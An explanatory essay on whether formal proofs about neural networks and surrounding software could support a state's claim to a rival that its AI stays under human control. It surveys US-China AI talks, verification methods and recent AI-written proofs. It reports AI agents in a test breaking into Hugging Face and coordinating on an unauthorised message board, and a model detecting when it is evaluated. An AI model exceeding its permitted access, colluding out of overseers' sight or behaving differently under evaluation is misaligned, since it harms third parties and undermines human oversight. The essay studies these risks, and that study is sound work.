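# Can proofs of narrow AI properties support one state's claim to another that its AI is under control?

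## What does a state claim when it says its AI is under control, and how could a proof help?

Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove that a program or machine has a precisely stated property. A proof covers every case its statement describes, including cases nobody has tested. Researchers also apply formal verification to artificial intelligence, where the results are typically modest. For example, they might prove that one network's output never exceeds a given number, or that no sufficiently small change to an image alters the label the network gives it.

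A state that competes with another in AI would like to know that its rival's systems will stay under human control, but it has little reason to take the rival's word for it. Some researchers have proposed that mathematical proof could make up for this lack of trust. How far it could do so depends on exactly what the rival claims about its systems.

### What the United States and China have told each other

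The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published ahead of the autumn 2026 talks, describes this as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It covers only that decision. The two leaders did not say how much of the warning and targeting work before it a machine may do, and they announced no way for either side to check the other. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed.

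Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a second round of commitments. The White House published its text on 25 September as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". President Donald Trump prefers that name for the whole technology, so it does not mean machines cleverer than people here. The next exchange is due "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

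Neither passage promises anything about how any AI system will behave, so there is nothing in them to check. Even the channel is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), the bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds no detail on either point. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), described the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement as "light on details" and noted a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

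The most specific of the statements concerns the use of force. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement to the broadcaster CNBC. According to a Reuters report of the interview, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but he also spoke more narrowly of "major military actions" and major operations. The first wording is much broader, since it would cover even the routing of a supply truck, and Bessent gave no threshold for "major". "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a machine's target list after a two-second glance is, in a sense, involved. Bessent mentioned no means of checking compliance. Eight days later Udinmwen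 (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The two governments also differ over which forum might handle any checking. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the American president rejected global rules while the Chinese president called for cooperation on safety. In September, according to Wu and Feng's Xinhua report *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry had said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it. For now, any inspections seem more likely to take place under a bilateral arrangement.

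Neither government has yet given the assurance a rival would want, which is that its own AI is, and will stay, under human control. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings cover who decides to use force, and the September agreement sets up a forum for talks and a hotline. Xi came closest. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that he said during the Washington visit that the technology must develop under human control, but he was stating a principle for all countries rather than vouching for Chinese systems.

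### What there is to be reassured about

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it, though definitions differ on how bad and how lasting the situation has to be. Misuse is different, because a criminal who uses an AI system to attack a bank still controls the system. Official statements often conflate the two. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of jointly preventing "misuse and abuse", in the words of The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). A state could keep a promise to do that and still lose control of a system that nobody had misused. Chinese officials do recognise this separate danger, and the country's cyberspace regulator has publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

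An incident from July 2026 helps illustrate the term. OpenAI was putting AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, through a cybersecurity test when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited the break-in as a reason for the two governments to keep talking, and added that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped to contain it. The agents acted outside their operators' control for a while, but people then stopped them, so the episode falls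 short of loss of control in the full sense. Other states still have reason to care, because the victim was a third party and a government hit by such an attack might mistake it for a deliberate one.

### Six statements inside one claim

A *control claim* is one state's statement to another that its AI systems are, and will stay, under human control. The *declaring state* makes the claim and offers evidence, which the *inspecting state* judges. To accept the claim, the inspecting state would need to believe at least six separate things.

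1. The declaring state has declared every relevant system. A *declared system* is one that it has told the inspecting state about. A laboratory or a military programme missing from the list could undo everything below.
2. The system that the inspectors examined is the one that is running. An AI model is a file, and an operator can swap one file for another in minutes without leaving a visible trace on the building.
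3. The system's outputs stay within bounds. Outputs are whatever leaves the machine: a number sent to a valve, a line of text, a command to another computer.
4. The effects of those outputs in the world stay acceptable. An ordinary-looking purchase order can be one step in a harmful plan, so this does not follow from the previous statement without knowledge of what happens next.
5. People can stop the system or change it. This takes more than a working switch. Somebody has to notice the trouble in time and be willing to act, and the system must not have copied itself elsewhere in the meantime.
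6. All of this survives updates. Developers retrain models, attach new tools to them and replace them, and evidence about last month's model is evidence about last month's model.

A state can be truthful about five of these and wrong, or lying, about the sixth. Perfect records on a hundred declared systems provide no assurance about an undeclared one. The public commitments cover little of this list. The Shenzhen understanding concerns only whether people can intervene, and only in military action, and the Lima affirmation is even narrower.

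### What a proof is

A formal proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from listed assumptions or earlier steps. A machine can check the chain because the rules leave no room for judgement. Such a proof establishes a *narrow property* of an AI system, which is an exact mathematical statement about a defined system under listed assumptions. The *specification* is the statement the prover sets out to establish about what the system must or must not do. Most interesting specifications also concern the system's surroundings, so their proofs also need a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change those surroundings.

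A toy case shows how the parts fit. Take a controller that fills a water tank with room for 100 litres. Once a minute it reads the level, *h*, and lets in *u* litres. Households draw off *d* litres in the same minute, where *d* is zero or more. The specification is that the tank never overflows, so *h* must never exceed 100. The world model is one line:

next level = *h* + *u* − *d*, with *d* ≥ 0.

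Suppose the engineers have proved two narrow properties of the controller: *u* is never more than 10, and *u* is 0 whenever *h* is above 90. If the level is 90 or lower, the next level is at most 90 + 10 − 0 = 100. If the level is above 90, the controller adds nothing and the level cannot rise. So a tank that holds at most 100 litres now will hold at most 100 litres a minute from now, and the same argument applies to every minute after that. A condition that holds at the start and after every step the model allows is an *invariant*. Proving this one takes a few lines and covers an endless number of possible futures, which no amount of watching the tank could do.

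If rain falls into the tank, the level can rise with the inlet shut, and the tank can overflow. The proof is still valid, but it assumed *d* ≥ 0, which rules out such a rise, so it doesn't apply to a tank open to the rain.

The controller's two properties belong to the third statement on the list, about outputs. The absence of an overflow belongs to the fourth, about effects. Only the world model connects the two properties to the absence of an overflow. If the engineers replaced the controller's few lines of code with a large neural network, the two properties would be much harder to prove, but the rest of the argument would not change.

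### Hard to find, easy to check

Many formal proofs can take a lot of computing and ingenuity to find, but checking them is mechanical. Similarly, it takes trial and error to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, without having to know or trust the person who supplied it.

A *proof tool* searches for a proof and writes it to a file called a *proof certificate*. The tool is usually large and complicated, and it may contain mistakes. But anyone can check the certificate without trusting whoever produced it, by running a second program, a *proof checker*, that confirms each step. The checker can be small enough for a suspicious party to write its own. Certificates can be very long, and longer ones take more time to check, but the checker never has to repeat the search.

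Proof certificates appeal to rival states because they require less trust than ordinary assurances, which rest on the character or competence of whoever gives them. When the declaring state's engineers say they tested the system, the inspecting state has to decide whether to believe them. With a certificate, the inspecting state can assume that the engineers are lying and their proof tool is full of bugs, and still run its own checker on its own computers, where a forged or faulty proof will fail at some step. The declaring state also benefits because it need not reveal how it found the proof, and it can demand certificates from the other side on the same terms.

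The inspecting state must still trust its own checker and understand what the proved statement means. It must also check that the mathematical object in the certificate corresponds to a real machine. In the tank example, a checker would accept the certificate whether or not the tank had a lid.

The inspecting state also learns little from a missing certificate. A *sound* method never certifies a false statement, but it can fail to certify a true one. A declaring state with a safe system may lack a certificate simply because its proof tool failed to find a proof. If a treaty treated a missing proof as a sign of a violation, it would lead to accusations against compliant states fairly often.

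### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed version of this hope. It is a position paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, pairs an AI system with three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a program that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate.

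Their definition sets conditions on each. The specification should encode a society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The guarantee must be quantitative. The world model should include all the potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. For the water tank, this would mean allowing for the heaviest rain anyone thinks possible and proving that the controller still meets the specification.

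These conditions are hard to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a specification that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Before anyone can prove that a system meets it, someone must define harm and causation mathematically. They grant that neither is easy to define in general, though theoretical proposals exist. Rival states would also have to agree on a specification, when collective deliberation is hard enough within one society. Otherwise, the inspecting state would have to write its own and ask the declaring state to meet it.

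The definition also allows weaker guarantees than the word "guaranteed" suggests. The strongest is a formal proof covering all inputs. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where no proof is found, or nobody can define the bad behaviour formally, the guarantee may be only an estimate of such a limit, which improves with more computing. Such an estimate might serve a developer well, but a rival state could not check it the way it checks a certificate, because it would have to judge how close the estimate had come to the true limit.

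In their paper's discussion section, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that certificates could let rival parties coordinate with minimal trust in one another, as nuclear verification did. Between two states, the declaring state would prove narrow properties of its systems and hand over the certificates, giving the inspecting state good reason to believe the control claim without having to take the declaring state's word for it. This is a conjecture about politics in a paper mostly about engineering, but it is clear enough to be right or wrong. The nuclear comparison makes it look somewhat stronger than it is, because inspectors of nuclear arms had physical objects to count.

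Tests are the obvious alternative to proofs, but they do not settle the matter alone. Testers can miss failures. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day. A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

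### Three kinds of gap

A narrow property can fall short of a control claim in different ways, and these need largely different remedies.

A *technical gap* is one that better algorithms, more computing power or better data could close without changing the statement to be proved. For example, a tool might prove that no slight change to the input alters a small network's decision, but run out of memory on a network a million times larger. The statement still makes sense for the larger network, and although nobody has proved it yet, someone may do so as soon as next year.

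A *conceptual gap* is one that remains even when the proof is perfect, either because the proved statement does not imply the claim or because the claim has no agreed formal meaning. For example, suppose a proof shows that a language model never issues any command on a forbidden list. The model could still persuade a human operator to type one of those commands. A faster proof tool would not close this gap. Closing it would take a better statement to prove, and it is not obvious that one exists.

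An *access gap* comes from what the declaring state does not show or the inspecting state cannot confirm. For example, the declaring state might supply a valid certificate about a particular network but refuse to let inspectors into the data centre to see which network is running there. It may have good reasons to refuse, since the network is valuable and inspectors could be spies. But the inspecting state then cannot confirm that the certificate applies to the network in use.

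These gaps affect the six statements unevenly. Checking that the list of declared systems is complete and that the examined system is the one running depends almost entirely on access, so progress in proving properties of networks will barely help. Proof is best suited to bounds on outputs, where the obstacles are mainly technical. Statements about acceptable effects and the power to intervene are conceptually difficult, because both depend on how people will respond to the system and on terms that do not yet have a generally accepted mathematical definition. Updates can reopen every gap at once. Each time the developers change the model, the declaring state needs a new proof, both states need to check whether the old specification still covers their concerns, and the inspecting state needs new evidence of what is running.

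## Which properties of a neural network, and of the software that runs it, can be proved today?

Proof suits limits on a system's outputs better than any other part of a control claim, because engineers can write such limits down exactly. Whether they can prove that a system stays within a limit depends on the system. A modern AI system usually consists of a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula, and the ordinary software that runs it. The network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image, multiplies and adds them using constants called parameters, and repeats this through many layers. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute its output for a given input, but a proof has to cover every input in some range, which is much harder.

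### The form of the statement

Most proofs about neural networks establish a statement of this form:

for every input *x* within distance *r* of *x*₀, the output *f*(*x*) satisfies *P*.

Here *x*₀ is a particular input, *r* is the largest change allowed, and *P* is a condition on the output. Distance often means the largest change to any single number in the input. If *P* is "the output is at most 10", the statement is an output bound. If *P* is "the score for *stop sign* stays above every other score", the statement is about *robustness*, meaning that a network's decision does not change when its input changes by less than a stated amount.

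Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical case. The input is a small colour photograph made up of 3,072 numbers, and *r* is 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. Each number may stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step, so there can be up to 3^3072 versions of the photograph. That number has 1,466 digits, so no testing programme could check every version, but a single proof covers them all. The proof applies only to versions of that photograph, and a different photograph needs its own proof.

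### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6. These are the points within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5). The network has two units in the middle and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The function max(0, *z*), which engineers call a ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is "on" when its *z* is positive and "off" otherwise. Suppose the engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.3.

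Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same bounds hold for *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 and *h*₂. Adding the upper bounds on *h*₁ and *h*₂ proves that *y* is at most 0.4, but this bound is too weak.

The true maximum is 0.2. *h*₁ reaches 0.2 only when *x*₂ is 0.4, and *h*₂ reaches 0.2 only when *x*₂ is 0.6. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it adds two maxima that cannot occur together. It is sound, but it cannot prove the true statement "*y* is at most 0.3". The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating, but says that they work well in practice.

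One remedy is to split the problem into cases, according to which units are on.

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Formula for *y* | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.2 |
| off | on | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 0.2 |
| on | on | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 0.2 |

In each case the formula is a straight line, so its maximum is easy to find. The four cases cover every input, so *y* is at most 0.2, which proves the 0.3 bound.

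Two undecided units gave four cases, and each further one can double the number, so *n* undecided units can need 2^*n* cases. Ten units can need 1,024 cases, and 300 can need more than 10^90. A unit that is always on or always off across the allowed inputs needs no split. Small values of *r* make proofs easier because they tend to leave fewer units undecided.

Probably no method can quickly check a property of every network. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 100 networks that its designer built from logic puzzles, so that the property fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that worked quickly on every ReLU network would also quickly determine whether any puzzle of this kind has a solution, and nobody has found a method that does. Given enough time, though, a computer can always determine whether the property holds, because the number of cases is finite. That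 is not true of every question about software.

### Solving, bounding and sampling

Constraint solving is the most direct approach. Engineers write each unit as a constraint that either *z* ≤ 0 and *h* = 0, or *z* ≥ 0 and *h* = *z*. They add the range of allowed inputs and the opposite of what they hope to prove, here *y* > 0.3, and give all the constraints to a general-purpose solver. Any numbers that satisfy them all are a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exist, the property holds. The method is exact, but the solver may have to check all 2^*n* cases, so it works best on small networks.

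Bound propagation improves on intervals by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It replaces the bend in each unit with a straight line that lies above it. When *z* is between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) is never more than 0.5*z* + 0.1. Using this line for both units gives

*y* ≤ 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + 0.1 = *x*₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3.

The *x*₂ terms cancel, and the 0.3 bound follows without any case split. That bound still wouldn't prove a target of 0.25, so a tool would now split on *h*₁. If *h*₁ is off, *y* equals *h*₂ and cannot exceed 0.2, so that branch is finished. If *h*₁ is on, the straight-line bound is still 0.3, and the tool has to split again on *h*₂, making three cases in total instead of four. Combining branching and bounding saves little here, but on a large network it can eliminate nearly all the cases. Most leading tools use this combination,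 running many branches at once on graphics processors.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. The engineers build a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the main theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Suppose the noise has spread σ, and the network gives the winning label with probability at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half. Then the vote cannot change for any alteration of the input smaller than

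*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The theorem is exact, but nobody knows *p*, so the engineers estimate it. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies that all get the same label, they can say with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.993, which makes *R* about 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, *R* rises only to about 1.91.

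This method works on a network of any size because it only requires running the network. But the guarantee is statistical, and it applies to the majority vote rather than to the network itself. The method is also poorly suited to rival states, because one state could pick 1,000 unanimous results from 10,000 mixed ones and show the other only those. Inspectors would therefore have to generate the noise themselves and see the network run.

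Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods like these by the strength of the guarantee they give.

| Level | What the method provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Tests, ad hoc at level 1 and standardised at level 2 |
| 3–5 | Automated searches for failures, which at level 5 also use the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever |
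| 8 | A search with a known measure of what it has not yet covered |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | A level 9 guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read |

They argue that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. Constraint solving and bound propagation are meant to reach level 9. Randomised smoothing arguably falls just short, because the limit it produces can be wrong, in this example up to one time in a thousand.

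### From aircraft to image classifiers

The best-known early success was checking neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers had compressed the system's very large lookup tables into 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used constraint solving to check ten properties of these networks, including that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

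The same networks still appear in VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must prove the property or produce a counterexample. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools settled all 186 aircraft questions within the 116-second limit for each, and the winning tool answered many of them in about two seconds. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

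The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the questions, or 94%. It proved the property in 59% of all cases and found a counterexample, which shows that the property does not hold, in 35%. The 94% figure depends heavily on what the organisers included, as some of the tool's results show.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
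|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

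Almost a third of the questions concerned tiny sentence classifiers. The tool also proved all 18 properties of a much larger network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties allowed changes to only one pixel, and others allowed changes throughout the image. Chinese companies were already releasing language models with a trillion parameters in 2025, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 has.

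The type of network also affects how much can be proved, perhaps more than its size does. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, yet the winning tool left 77 of their 200 questions open. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. Its attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products poorly. The benchmark's designers made the task easier by cutting the networks down to two or three layers, but harder by discarding images that a simple method could settle. These networks correctly label only about 60% of photographs, even when the photographs are unaltered.

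Engineers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way to classify ordinary objects. When each number in the image may change by up to 2/255, one such network labels 84% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and a verification tool can certify 66%. When the allowed change is 8/255, the figures fall to 57% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers label well over 95% of the same photographs correctly. A state racing a rival is unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy in its most important systems.

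### A proof without a certificate

The competition also shows that a reported proof can be hard to check. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, including the 77 that the overall winner could not prove. This might be a breakthrough, but it might also be a bug, since ACT finished tenth overall and the organisers counted ten of its answers elsewhere as incorrect. The benchmark does little to settle the matter, because its designers removed every image for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. Under the rules, a reported proof is accepted unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and none did.

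A proof certificate would confirm that a tool's answer is correct, but the competition does not yet require one. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal and note that research on producing such proofs is growing. For rival states, the lack of certificates matters more than a few percentage points on a benchmark, because the inspecting state would have to trust the tool. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

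Rounding is a further problem, because many proof tools treat a network's numbers as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds them at every step. An input very close to the limit may satisfy the property in exact arithmetic and violate it on a real chip, or the reverse. The organisers now test counterexamples with one fixed version of the software, which makes their rulings repeatable, but they concede that borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation. A certificate exchanged between states would therefore need to specify the arithmetic as well as the network. Both this problem and the previous one are technical gaps, and some tools already account for rounding.

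### What researchers have proved about language models

In the competition, the proofs about sentence classifiers come closest to proofs about chatbots. The classifiers detect whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, and whether a user is asking for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. To define a property, the researchers reworded a sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The property is that the small network puts every point in the box into the right class.

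The proof succeeded in 418 of the 1,080 cases and failed in the other 662, even though the researchers had trained the network to resist such changes. The successful proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of may also fall outside the box. Ladner and colleagues say that such classifiers could screen the inputs to a larger system. That is a sensible use, but it would not prove anything about the larger system.

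Other researchers analyse the text that a language model generates. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, so its possible outputs form a branching tree. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, which systematically explores the states a system can reach, to a bounded part of this tree. The bound is essential because even following only the five most likely tokens at each step produces almost ten million texts after ten steps. A chatbot's answer often runs to hundreds of tokens, and an agent's work can run to millions. The result can be exact for the branches it covers, but a dangerous continuation may lie on a branch that the tool left out.

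Proofs can also show that a model did its arithmetic correctly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a system for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in versions with roughly 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. zkGPT takes under 25 seconds to produce a proof, about 101 kilobytes in size, that the model computed a particular output from a particular input. It uses simplified, lower-precision arithmetic and does not yet cover training or long answers. Such a proof could help when a verifier lacks full access, because the owner can keep some of the data secret. But it doesn't show that the output is good, since zkGPT can also prove that the model computed a harmful answer correctly.

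Researchers have begun trying to extend bound propagation to larger language models. The team behind NeuralSAT, the tool that came fourth, released a paper in September 2026 that its title describes as work "towards" verifying large GPT models. So far, the successful proofs concern small classifiers, limited sets of continuations or the correctness of a calculation. None shows that a large language model will avoid some kind of behaviour whatever the prompt.

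### Proofs about the software around the network

It is in some ways easier to prove properties of ordinary software than of a neural network. Programmers have reasons for the code they write, and a proof can often follow those reasons step by step, whereas the parameters of a trained network come with no such reasons to follow.

The standard example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core program of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced in August that it had completed the kernel's security proofs for a widely used family of Arm chips, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. These proofs establish that, under a published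 list of assumptions, the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation.

This kind of proof matters for control because it limits what an AI system can do, whatever its network computes. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents had found a way to communicate although they were supposed to be isolated. A proof of isolation can rule out whole classes of such leaks without any analysis of the agents. It cannot rule out harm through a channel that the operators opened on purpose, such as web access. Also, most AI systems run on Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody would attempt to verify all of it if each line took as much work as in seL4.

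AI is now quickly reducing the effort that such proofs take. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. Strong evidence for his prediction appeared within a year. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof of the theorem. A group of mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024.

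Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a joint project with the formal methods company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on unusual inputs to find crashes. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs ran to 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

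Each existing test runs a piece of code on many inputs and reports any crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted each test into a formal specification, and Claude then had to prove that no input could cause a crash. While doing so, it found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

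EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers only inputs under 64 megabytes and 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into a library. It does not cover code that none of those tests reach. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor much less common in data centres than Intel's and AMD's. A library proved never to crash may still return wrong answers, whereas the seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires.

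Two later projects overcame some of these limits within three weeks. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor that Intel and AMD make. On 10 November, Google researchers published a much deeper result about `libsignal`, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved at the level of Arm machine code that `libsignal` has several of the security properties its designers intended. One is that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.

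The Signal project also suggests what an inspecting state would have to do. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a proof checker can verify. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works, and a mistake there could make a valid proof worthless. A team of experts could read those lines in a few weeks, but agreeing that the lines express the right requirements might take longer.

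### Where the bugs were in verified software

Software can fail even when its proof is correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that spread data or work across several computers. The builders had proved each system correct, but code review and testing revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

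None of the 16 bugs found were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications, which left out something that mattered, and two were in the verification tools.

Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes are a small sample, but their pattern suggests where an inspecting state should look first and helps explain why the recent projects work on compiled code. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, makes no mistakes. As Leip points out, a proof about the machine instructions does not need that assumption. It still needs an accurate description of the processor and the operating system.

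### Which limits are shrinking

The limits on software proofs are mostly technical, and AI is reducing them month by month. A year ago, expert labour cost too much for most such projects. There is no obvious reason why bounds such as 64 megabytes or 239 entry points should last. AI-written proofs might soon cover much of the software that confines an AI system, including the code that restricts its network access and records its actions, if somebody writes the specifications.

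Progress on neural networks will probably be slower. AI can improve the tools. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, directed by two researchers at Stony Brook University, took two months to write Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. The organisers counted none of its answers as incorrect. But a better tool still has to handle attention layers and very large numbers of undecided units. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a different approach, in which ordinary code that AI writes or extracts from the network replaces the network in a critical role, and that code is then verified. This might work for a controller, but nobody knows how to do it for a general-purpose chatbot.

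Even if all these technical gaps closed and a tool could quickly prove the robustness of the largest chatbot, the proof would show only that small changes to a prompt do not alter some feature of the answer. That would help against users who get round safeguards with odd spellings, but it would be little evidence about the system's aims, because a system can pursue a bad aim consistently. Robustness can even be undesirable, because adding "not" to a request is a small change that should alter the answer.

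A more ambitious specification would require that the chatbot never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the world. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, which is difficult when nobody understands its inner workings. A robustness proof avoids both problems because the property it proves doesn't mention harm, so a chatbot that gave the same harmful advice however the user phrased the question would still satisfy that property.

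## What does a proof about a modelled environment say about the real one?

Most of what a rival state fears from an AI system would happen outside the computer. A proof about those effects needs a model of the world, and its conclusion applies to the real world only as far as that model is accurate.

### An invariant proof for a power line

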